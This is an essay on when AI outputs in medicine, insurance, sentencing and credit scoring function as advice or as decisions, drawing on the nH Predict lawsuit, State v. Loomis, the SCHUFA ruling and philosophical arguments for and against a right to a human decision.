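Lange's alternative is a rule for when to defer. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain. For instance, the patient is a child and the developers tested the system only on adults.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as survival estimates for elderly patients that keep coming out too low.
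- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the new test result.

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange adds that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice that one of the conditions holds. He thinks narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation can come close.

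This is closer to pre-emption than Lange's description suggests. He defines the total-evidence view as integrating the system's output with the user's own reasons, but when none of the four conditions holds, the user's own reasons make no difference. Most of the conditions also concern the source's field, errors or rivals, and a pre-emptionist can accept those. Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, recognise defeaters that concern a source's credibility. Only the condition about novel evidence lets the doctor's own knowledge of the patient count, so much of the practical dispute is about cases like the test result.

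Accepting the system's output by default leaves the system advisory as long as the default applies only to beliefs. Lange's rule is about whether to believe something, and a doctor who accepts the 10% figure by default still has to decide who gets the bed. If a hospital extends the default to recommendations, a strict reading of Lange's condition about validated domains would always forbid deference, because no test data could validate the value choice inside a recommendation.

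Other outputs are purely factual but still determine what happens. If a hospital's rule is that patients with less than a 5% chance of benefit don't get a bed, the estimate decides the case. Suppose one of Lange's conditions holds in 5 cases out of 100. The system's output decides the other 95, and the system counts as an adviser only if someone checked all 100 for those conditions. To check, a doctor needs access to the patient's chart, knowledge of how the developers tested the system, and time. Without them she falls back on "otherwise defer" in every case, and an observer can't tell her from a doctor who checked and found nothing.

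Lange says his account gives an epistemic argument for human control, because somebody has to notice when the conditions hold. The argument does support human control, but only by people in a position to notice.

### How advice comes to settle outcomes

An organisation can turn advice into decisions without changing anyone's formal powers, for example by letting the system select the options. Writing about research teams in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out that an actor who controls which alternatives and evidence others see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. If twelve patients could benefit from the bed and the screen shows only A and B, the doctor still makes the final choice, but the software has already excluded the other ten.

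Defaults can also turn advice into a decision. If software asks a doctor to approve B, the bed isn't reserved until the doctor answers. But if it reserves the bed for B unless the doctor objects within 15 minutes, a doctor busy with a resuscitation approves B by doing nothing.

A hospital might sensibly ask doctors to write down their reasons when they override a recommendation. But if it asks nothing of doctors who follow one, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. At five minutes per explanation, a doctor who overrides 8 of the 40 recommendations in a shift spends 40 minutes writing. If a patient dies after an override, the file also contains a signed explanation that a lawyer can challenge, whereas it would contain only a line of software output if the doctor had followed the recommendation.

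Managers can also evaluate staff by how often they agree with the system. A doctor who must agree with it in 95% of cases can override it in only 5 out of 100, even if she has good reason to override it in 12. Her manager has in effect capped her overrides before she sees any patients.

Or the doctor may not have enough time to check. If a proper check takes ten minutes because it means reading the chart and examining the patient, a doctor with two minutes can say yes or no but can't find out which answer is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, strengthens the effect of all these arrangements, but they would constrain even a perfectly alert doctor.

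### nH Predict and the 1% target

A Minnesota lawsuit may show how some of this works in practice. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, manages skilled nursing facility stays for patients who leave hospital and are covered by Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients.

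In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. They say the company set targets for keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and disciplined and fired employees who deviated. Healthcare Finance News credits the claim about the 1% goal to an investigation by the news outlet STAT.

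One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so such a target would leave employees almost no discretion if it applied to each patient. If it applied to the average of an employee's cases, she could give one patient five extra days only by cutting about five days from others. Either way, if she met the target, the tool would determine how much care her patients received as a group, regardless of who signed the denials.

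UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about targets and discipline. According to the company's earlier *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't determine that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to a physician, and only physicians issue denials, "without relying on nH Predict". Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although they set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

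Even if all of that is accurate, the estimate still has some influence over when a patient's coverage is reviewed. A patient with an estimate of 14 days might face a review a week earlier than one with an estimate of 21. This is much weaker than control over the result, since the physician can find on day 14 that the patient still needs daily skilled care. The estimate's effect on the result would depend on what the physicians see and how the company judges their work.

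The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is hard to accept as it stands because they infer it from appeals. They say that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which UnitedHealth denies, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Together, the two figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals for every 100,000 denials. The other 99,800 patients may well have had weaker cases. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different insurance market, but if the appeal rate for these patients is anywhere near as low, the initial denial is almost always final.

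In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He allowed two contract claims to proceed, which concern whether UnitedHealth complied with the statement in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

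In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on, among other things, whether nH Predict was designed to replace physicians' decisions, how much it was projected to save, the company's internal AI Review Board, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. The plaintiffs didn't get the source code, data or rules behind the tool. That seems the right priority for the question of who decides, because nobody can tell from source code whether a nurse would have lost her job for ignoring the tool's output.

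The court also cited a US Senate investigation, published in October 2024, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth supplied staff and procedures as well as the tool, the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. As of early September 2026, it had not certified a class and had extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing experts to 14 October.

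### A risk score in the courtroom

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on how a judge may use a risk score. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

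Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a method that its developer kept secret, and that a score built from group data denied him an individualised sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when assessing whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is proprietary and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. In a concurrence, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

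The ruling comes close to writing a total-evidence view into law, and it is hard to enforce. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That addresses the right question, but he had already seen the scores when he answered it. Other people can't easily tell whether his independent reasons led him to the sentence or came to him afterwards, and he may not be able to either. The warnings have a similar problem, because a judge who reads that scores may be biased still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

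### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after getting information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

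Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing a credit score could be such a decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that it is when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan applicant with an insufficient score.

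The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, OQ could demand an explanation of the automated logic only from the lender, which usually doesn't have that information. SCHUFA has it, but would have had no duty to explain because it only supplied advice.

On this approach, whether a score is advice or a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. It is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cutoff, and probably advice if the bank's staff regularly lend to people below it. This is awkward for SCHUFA, because its own duties depend on its customers' habits. The judges also set no percentage for "strongly". Refusal in almost every case is enough, but they left open whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

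The Wisconsin judges looked for reasons independent of the score, while the EU judges looked at what usually happened to people with low scores. A pattern of outcomes is harder to fake than written reasons, since a loan officer could write a plausible explanation for rejecting every applicant the score had already ruled out. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officer simply followed the score, because someone who carefully checked a very good adviser's recommendations would also accept almost all of them.

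### Testing whether a role is advisory

To tell careful agreement from rubber-stamping, a hospital can have doctors record their own judgment in a sample of cases before they see the system's answer. In the earlier example, they would disagree with the system about 34 patients in 100. If their final answers differ from the system's in only one case, they have switched to its answer in 33 of the 34 disagreements. The system was right in 27 of those 34, so which cases doctors override is a better sign of careful judgment than how many they override. If doctors are using what they know, they should override the system more often for patients whose new test results never reached it.

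The hospital can also run an experiment on simulated cases, keeping the patients the same, switching the recommendation from B to A, and measuring how often the doctors' choice switches too. If their choice nearly always switches, the recommendation determines who gets the bed.

Access to evidence is easier to check. The doctor should be able to open the four survival estimates and see both the limit on life-years and the patients the software left off the screen. Zheng and colleagues also want the person who approves a recommendation to be able to see objections, ask for further checks and escalate it. Otherwise, they warn, approval may become "ceremonial". They add that explanations and confidence scores don't make oversight substantive by themselves.

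A hospital can compare how long doctors take to approve a recommendation with how long a proper check takes. If a proper check takes ten minutes and half of the approvals come within 40 seconds, at least half of them weren't based on a proper check after the recommendation appeared.

Forms, targets, pay reviews and disciplinary files show the burdens staff face for disagreeing with the system. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of this material. The most telling comparison is between staff who wrongly overrode the system and staff who wrongly followed it. If only those who overrode it face an inquiry, a cautious employee will follow it even when she has good reason not to. A hospital could reduce that pressure by investigating both kinds of mistake in the same way, and by asking doctors for a short written reason in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not they followed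 the system.

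## Is anyone owed a human decision?

Suppose the hospital buys a system that always gives the bed to the right patient. It takes a second to reach the decision that careful, well-informed people would agree on after a month of argument. Tonight it gives the bed to B, and A dies. A's family can't complain that the choice was wrong, but can they still complain that a machine made it?

No automated system is free of mistakes, but imagining one that is helps separate two complaints that usually come together. Most people who object to being refused by a machine also suspect that the refusal was a mistake. If mistakes were the only problem, a good enough machine would solve it. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas separates the significance of a machine acting in a person's place from the question of how well the machine works.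 He thinks people neglect this significance because it is "somewhat nebulous and contested". Philosophers have tried to clarify it by appealing to respect, answerability and the reasons behind a decision.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) focuses on people whose roles already give them duties towards those they decide about, such as doctors and judges. It mostly leaves aside weapons and self-driving cars, where a person may have no time to step in. Susienka argues that when people in these roles face a grave decision, someone has to "bear the moral weight" of it. The decider has to understand what the decision will do to this particular person's life, endorse the decision and accept it as their own. Being the person to blame if things go wrong is not enough. Bearing this weight is often uncomfortable, and Susienka would worry about anyone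 who felt nothing.

She builds on recognition respect, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To show someone recognition respect is to treat them as a person whose standing must count in how one deliberates and acts. It differs from esteem. A judge may think very little of a burglar and still owe him recognition respect, because he is a human moral agent. The argument runs:

1. Someone who faces a grave decision by a person with duties towards them has a claim to recognition respect.
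2. They receive it only if someone bears the moral weight of the decision.
3. An AI system can't bear that weight.
4. So if the system decides, they go without respect that others owe them, even when the decision is correct.

Susienka supports the third premise by arguing that AI systems lack self-consciousness and emotion and don't share human vulnerability. She grants that many of them are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. She also objects that AI systems make judgments about people who resemble the patient, when the patient deserves a judgment about their own case. This objection is weaker, because doctors also base a prognosis on what happened to other patients.

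Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, distinguishes dignity as the status people have as reasoning agents from dignity as the respectful treatment that should follow from that status. A machine's decision doesn't lower A's status, but Susienka argues that the people around A fail to treat A with the respect it calls for.

Susienka thinks the decision-maker loses something too. A judge who has to sentence the person in front of her keeps having to ask whether the law is just. If software issues the sentences, nobody is in that position. In the hospital, a doctor who has explained the life-years rule to ten families may press the board to change it, which may never occur to a doctor who has only watched beds fill up. Susienka draws on John Dewey, who held that people stop feeling responsible for their society when they feel shut out of its decisions. She predicts that AI would have the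 same effect, which is plausible, but she has no measurements to support it.

One objection is that a court run by unbiased software would treat everyone as moral equals, because everyone would go through the same procedure. Susienka replies that the same procedure doesn't provide recognition, because nobody in that court would see the defendant as an equal who is in a vulnerable position.

Lotteries make this reply harder to accept. The Seattle committee considered drawing straws, which cannot recognise anyone, yet many people think a draw is the respectful way to choose between two patients with equal claims. Susienka could answer that people adopt the draw for a good reason and stand behind the result, but a hospital board can do the same with an AI system. She would do better to say that the system, unlike the straws, ranks people. Telling A that B had the stronger claim passes a judgment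 on A's claim that a draw does not, and perhaps only a person should pass it. This answer saves the argument but limits it to decisions that weigh one person's claim against another's or judge what someone deserves.

Susienka accepts that people might sometimes choose an AI system as the best option overall, provided they are honest about the loss. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which.

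### Someone to answer for the decision

In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a problem with machines that learn. A manufacturer can answer for a machine that does what its designers built it to do. If a system goes on changing its own rules while in use, its makers and operators can't predict its behaviour, and blaming them seems unfair. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons. If one of them wrongly killed a civilian, he argued, the programmers wouldn't have picked the target, the commander wouldn't have picked it either, and punishing a machine makes no sense. For the hospital, the argument would run:

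1. When a decision costs someone their life or liberty, some person must be answerable for it.
2. People are fairly answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee and control what a learning system decides in a particular case.
4. So a learning system shouldn't make such decisions.

If the system is always right, there are no mistakes to blame anyone for, and much of the worry disappears. But A still died because B got the bed, and the family can reasonably expect somebody to explain why and listen to their reply.

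The usual objection is that the people who design and deploy a system can answer for it. A haulage firm that sends out an untrained driver answers for the crash, even though nobody at the firm could have foreseen which car the lorry would hit. The second premise therefore demands too much foresight. The hospital board knew the system would decide who got beds, and it could have tested the system first or turned it down. Ulgen argues similarly that, in law, AI may break the chain of responsibility unless some human remains responsible throughout design, development and deployment.

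Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap can reply that when responsibility is spread over so many people, each bears very little of it. The engineers, the people who labelled the data, the board and the doctor on duty each did a small part, and A's family may never meet anyone who will say "I did this". The hospital could name someone in advance to take responsibility, but a person who had no power over the system would only be a scapegoat.

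The reply shows that naming someone isn't enough, but not that a person must make each choice. It is enough if the named person can change the rule, suspend the system and give the family an explanation. A system would still fail if its supplier kept the formula secret, because the board could explain why it bought the system, but nobody at the hospital could explain why A lost.

Susienka says her complaint is different. Doctors and judges are already identifiable people with duties, so it need not be unclear whom to hold accountable. She objects to their handing that duty over, and would object even if the decision were right and somebody had agreed to answer for it.

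### Reasons and reciprocity

The remaining argument concerns why the decider decides as they do, and where they stand in relation to the person affected:

1. In some decisions, it matters that the decider acts for the right reasons and is the affected person's equal.
2. An AI system doesn't act for reasons in this sense, and it is nobody's fellow citizen.
3. So handing it such a decision sacrifices something of value, even when the decision is correct.

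Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the part about reasons with two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as rules for a machine to follow, which no longer applies if the machine is always right. The second, which still applies, compares an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who wants to be a soldier. He would obey every law of war and shoot only legitimate targets, but the moral reasons for sparing anyone would mean nothing to him, and most people would be uneasy about sending him to war. To take something as a reason, an agent must at least have it in mind as counting for or against an act, and Purves and his co-authors hold that AI has no such attitudes.

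One might reply that armies already contain some sociopaths. Purves and colleagues answer that failing to screen out a few is different from adopting a policy of deploying many.

They accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that can spare civilians but not to an ordinary one, which doesn't choose its targets and so can't choose them for the wrong reasons. They think the lack of right reasons always counts against a machine, but other considerations, such as far fewer wrongful deaths, can outweigh it. They therefore don't conclude that armies should keep the ordinary mines. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, extend the discussion beyond war to decisions about who receives benefits and burdens, which would include allocating hospital beds.

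A critic can object that the reasons belong to the people who use the machine. If the board adopts the survivors rule because it wants as many patients as possible to live, it is acting for a good reason through the software, much as a doctor acts through a drip that adjusts the dose. This reply works well for an explicit formula, because the board can say that B gets the bed because it improves B's chances more than A's. It works badly for a system that learned to imitate earlier doctors, which may pick the right patient every time without anyone at the hospital knowing which consideration decided the choice. The objection from Purves and his colleagues is therefore strongest where people have left the value choice for the machine to learn.

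Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, focuses more on the relationship between the decider and the person affected. He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient with a suspected tumour may care only about getting the most accurate answer. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge, he argues, loses a reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. The machine does not share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it to account as they could a human judge.

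Tasioulas has a separate argument for cases with no single best answer. A judge deciding on bail may have to weigh the risk that the accused absconds, the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's children. Several decisions may be reasonable, and Tasioulas sees value in people choosing among them. He admits that this conflicts with treating like cases alike and doesn't claim that either must take priority. This argument doesn't apply when a machine finds the one right answer, but he says his argument from reciprocity still does.

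The 2022 essay doesn't mention a right to a human decision. Tasioulas gave a lecture at Princeton University in May 2023 titled *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and a Right to a Human Decision*. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he discusses whether such a right is making progress in law. He calls better outcomes from AI a "massive 'if'" at present. Even if AI did produce them, he says, it would still matter whether a system could justify its decisions and answer for them.

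A courtroom's reciprocity is open to doubt, since the defendant will never sentence the judge. Someone defending the idea can reply that both live under the same law. The judge could be tried one day herself, and she knows what it would mean to lose five years with her children. These facts distinguish her from a machine, though she may not think about them when she sentences someone.

The bed case falls somewhere between the diagnosis and the criminal sentence. Giving the bed to B doesn't condemn or blame A, so there is less need for a fellow citizen to judge the case. But it does rank A's claim below B's, whereas a diagnosis only reports a fact about A's body.

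### Huq's case against the right

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) concludes against such a right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers decisions in which a state coerces people or allocates benefits to them, such as bail and welfare. People choose a tool's training data, its inputs and the outcome it predicts, so every machine decision already depends on human decisions. The right would therefore add something new only if it required human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. Huq examines four kinds of reason why that moment might matter.

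The first ground is accuracy. Huq doubts that people are generally more accurate than machines at tasks either could do, and if the machine is always right, this ground no longer applies.

The second kind of answer concerns the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or give reasons. Huq doesn't think existing law gives much weight to taking part for its own sake. American defendants may choose their own lawyer, for example, but most then let the lawyer speak for them. Someone might also hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

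The argument about giving reasons is more serious, and Huq tests it on a real case. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq responds that a right of human review would also help people who were correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors.

Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants for housing, 50 of them wrongly. Half of the 50 appeal, and so do 100 of the 950 rightly refused. If the reviewer judges 80% of each group correctly, she grants 20 of the 25 good appeals and 20 of the 100 bad ones. That leaves 30 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful grants, which is still 50 mistakes. Someone who thinks wrongly refusing a home is worse than wrongly granting one would still call this an improvement. Huq would point out that housing is scarce, so a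 wrongful grant may keep out somebody in need. He would rather repair the system for everyone than correct its mistakes one appeal at a time.

Huq's third group of answers concerns the quality of the decision itself. One is that the state may owe people reasons, though it often gives none, as when a trial judge overrules an objection or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Where reasons are required, Huq argues, designers can build them into the system in advance.

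Or perhaps the state owes people a decision about them as individuals, not as members of a group. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can see that it is. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner has lost a bet, but the friend probably has a problem with her eyesight, because her belief, unlike the owner's, was supposed to depend on the actual screen.

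A conviction based on group statistics is like the owner's bet. The defendant would face the same evidence whether or not he had committed the crime, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to obey the law. Huq concludes that such evidence may serve for predictions but is poorly suited to findings of guilt. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the defendant has no complaint on that ground. This seems to overlook that an innocent man convicted on his neighbours' record has a very strong complaint of his own. But his complaint is about the evidence, whoever decides the case, because a human judge could convict him on the same statistics and a machine could consider evidence about him in particular.

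The last group of answers concerns effects on society. Requiring a human decision may slow the state down, which could be welcome if the alternative is cheap and frequent drone strikes. It may also stop officials from trusting machines too much, limit the power of large organisations, or keep the law open to change. Huq takes these benefits seriously but doubts that an individual right is the way to secure them, because it would rely on scattered and often vulnerable people to check powerful institutions, when audits or limits on those institutions would do so more directly.

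He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail for later work. This right would help Catherine Taylor, because the agency would have to fix the background checks that misidentified her. It wouldn't help A's family, who still have a complaint even though the system in their case is already as well calibrated as a system can be.

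Huq and Susienka partly address different questions about dignity. Huq distrusts the word, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. He argues that a quick, dismissive hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that an impersonal machine may spare people that. His example is Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users reportedly find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. But those users were seeking help, and nobody was refusing them anything. Susienka's claim is about what others owe a person, regardless of how that person feels. A judge who decides someone's case by coin toss disrespects them even if they never find out. Huq's point is stronger against anyone who expects real courts and welfare offices to provide the recognition that Susienka describes.

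### The hurried judge

Suppose a judge hears 60 bail cases in three hours and spends most of each three-minute hearing reading the next file. On Susienka's account, she hasn't borne the moral weight of any of her decisions. If she is also indifferent, she resembles the sociopathic soldier, who gets the answers right without caring why they are right. Her only clear advantage over the machine is answerability, since she is a named person whom a higher court can ask to explain her decisions.

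So a right merely to a human decision would be worth little. The arguments support a right to a decision-maker who pays attention, which takes time. Giving each defendant 15 minutes would take five times as many hours of judges' time. If the court can't find those hours, having a human judge decide doesn't satisfy that right. Susienka can still argue that a judge, unlike a machine, could do better, which is a reason to hire more judges but does little for a defendant who appears today.

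### The patient who prefers the machine

A patient may have good reasons for wanting the software to decide. Susienka mentions people who have repeatedly suffered biased treatment in countries with a history of applying the law unequally, and she wouldn't stop them from having an AI judge. But she would also want their society to ask why they had come to prefer one. She takes the same view of a 2021 poll in which more than half of the Europeans surveyed supported replacing some legislators with AI.

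If the right to a human decision belongs to the patient, the patient can waive it. Lawmakers could then write it as an opt-out, or as an appeal to a person after the machine has decided, instead of banning machine decisions. But some of the arguments aren't about the patient's claims. If handing over the decision diminishes the doctor, the patient's consent doesn't change that. Consent also doesn't give the machine the right reasons for its decision. Only a ban would fully answer those two worries, and it would force human judgment on patients who had asked to be spared it.

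Waivers also work badly when one decision affects two people. If one wants the software to decide and the other wants a doctor, the hospital can't satisfy both. It could require a human decision unless everyone affected agrees to waive it, but patients in intensive care are often unconscious and can't agree to anything. And a patient who accepts a machine's answer now because a doctor's would take nine hours hasn't freely chosen the machine.

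### The messenger

Now suppose the system chooses B, and a doctor kindly breaks the news to A's family and stays with them for an hour. Susienka holds that reporting a system's output falls short of taking responsibility for it. By her test, the doctor must also have made the judgment her own. If the doctor can neither explain the result nor change it, she doesn't close the responsibility gap either, even if she signs a form.

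Human judges sometimes act as messengers too. When a statute fixes the sentence for a crime, the judge announces a punishment chosen years earlier by legislators who never met the defendant. Some people object to mandatory sentences for this reason, and Susienka's argument supports their objection. Anyone who accepts mandatory sentences has to explain why legislators may settle a case in advance but a hospital board may not.

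The doctor's hour with the family still has value because it gives them attention from someone who understands their loss, which is part of recognition respect. A hospital might reasonably let the system choose and have its doctors spend their time on conversations like this one. Susienka would regard that as a compromise, but it would be much better for a family than being told by text message.

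### Which decisions the arguments cover

Susienka's argument applies to grave decisions made by people who owe the person affected a duty of care or justice. She expects the protected cases to concern liberty, health and relationships. A prison sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment would clearly qualify. Machines may still estimate B's chances, read scans and schedule staff, provided a person takes responsibility for what follows. If the reply about lotteries is right, the argument also permits random selection between equal claims.

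The demand for answerability applies more widely, to any decision that could do someone serious harm, including a refused loan or a lost job. But it is less strict, because a machine may make the decision if a named person can explain it, hear objections and put things right. A formula could therefore be used for the bed, as long as it was published.

The argument from reasons and reciprocity is strongest where one party condemns or kills another, so it covers criminal sentencing and the choice of targets in war. It is weaker for the decision about the bed, and weaker still if the board wrote the rule and knows the reasons for it. It barely applies to diagnosis. Purves and his co-authors would set aside their part of the argument if doing so saved enough lives.

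Huq leaves much more to machines, including predictions about bail and decisions about welfare. But he wouldn't let one choose between A and B if that meant deciding whether survivors or life-years matter more. He says machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which rules them out for much of what courts do at trial. His reason is technical, since he sees no prospect of machines making such decisions well. If a machine always chose the right patient, he would have no reason left to keep it from choosing, and A's family would need an argument like Susienka's.

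## Does knowing better give a right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others. He asks anyone who claims power on those grounds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question applies to an AI system, even if it chose better than doctors which patient should get the last intensive-care bed.

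Estlund divides the case for epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most, into three claims: political questions have right answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He is willing to grant the first two claims but denies that authority follows from them, and he calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy.

The argument for the machine has the same gap:

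1. The AI system judges better than people who should get the bed.
2. So the AI system should decide who gets the bed.

The argument that an AI system should have the final say because it judges better depends on an unstated premise, that whoever judges a matter better is entitled to decide it. This is false as a general rule. A weather forecaster knows more about storms than the harbour master but can't close the port.

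If doctors get 80 out of 100 allocations right and the system gets 95, somebody must still authorize the system to decide, even if that requirement seems petty beside the 15 extra correct allocations. Those 15 are an excellent reason for somebody with authority over the beds to give the system the job. Legislators gave many central banks control of interest rates because they expected the banks to set them better, and legislators can take that control back. Estlund's objection therefore supports the mildest version of human primacy, in which a machine may allocate beds as long as people have delegated the decision to it.

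Estlund thinks knowledge can't confer political power by itself because such power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Even people who agree that some of us are wiser disagree about who they are. An AI system does better than a would-be philosopher king on part of this test, because the hospital can compare its survival estimates with what happened to patients, and A's family can check the same figures as B's. But to score the system on whether the number of survivors matters more than life-years, someone would first have to decide which answers are right, and anyone who rejected those answers would reject the score.

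Human decision-makers also have to justify their authority. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subjected to incompetent decisions, as when a jury convicts a defendant without following the evidence. A doctor who gets 20 cases in 100 wrong can point to her licence and her post, but these only show who put her in charge, not why she should stay in charge when a better method is available. Competence matters in Estlund's theory too, where democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance.

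### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gives knowledge a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate when people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by judging for themselves. Suppose a doctor must set a child's dose of a dangerous drug. She already has reason to make the dose high enough to work and low enough not to poison the child. If she misjudges one dose in 100 and a dosing system misjudges one in 1,000, she will act on those reasons better by following the system.

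A reliable AI system might therefore seem to qualify as an authority. Raz's test depends on what following a directive achieves, and it doesn't seem to require that an authority be elected or appointed. Such authority, like the expertise it rests on, would be limited to particular fields and people.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected in 2010 that passing this test doesn't give anyone the right to command. You might have a better pension if you followed a financial expert's every instruction, but the expert couldn't demand that you do so. Likewise, a doctor who ignores the dosing system may be negligent, but she wrongs the child, not the software. If Darwall is right, Raz has explained when it is wise to follow someone's directives, but Estlund's question remains open.

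In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. When choosing whom to marry, deciding for oneself is plausibly more important. A matching service might pick a better spouse than you would, but making the service more accurate wouldn't remove the objection to letting it choose.

People can dispute which matters the exception covers, because there is no agreed list. It also protects less human decision-making than it may seem to. It covers people who want to run their own lives, but it hardly helps a doctor who wants to decide for herself whether patient A or B gets the bed. Her independence matters little compared with the patients' interest in a good decision.

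### A patient refuses the operation

A singer has throat cancer. An AI system estimates that she has a 70% chance of being alive in five years if surgeons remove her voice box, and a 55% chance with radiotherapy, which would probably save her voice. It recommends surgery, and she refuses.

If the designers built the system only to maximise survival, it leaves out something she cares about and fails Raz's test without any need for the exception. They could fix this by having it ask about her voice. Suppose they do, and the system still recommends surgery because nearly everyone like her adapts within two years and is glad to be alive. It may well be right about her, but she may still refuse. Operating anyway would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone for their own good.

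Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change what a person values. Ji argues that a system can estimate a health outcome but can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives with it. This counts against treating the 70% figure as decisive. But the singer doesn't know what life without her voice will be like either, so her claim to the decision rests on the fact that it is her life, rather than on knowing better.

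Other people can respect the singer's autonomy and still correct her mistakes. John Stuart Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the singer refuses surgery because she mistakenly thinks radiotherapy offers the same chance of survival, her doctors should correct her, and the system's estimates can help them do it. Once she understands the odds, they have no similar excuse for overruling her.

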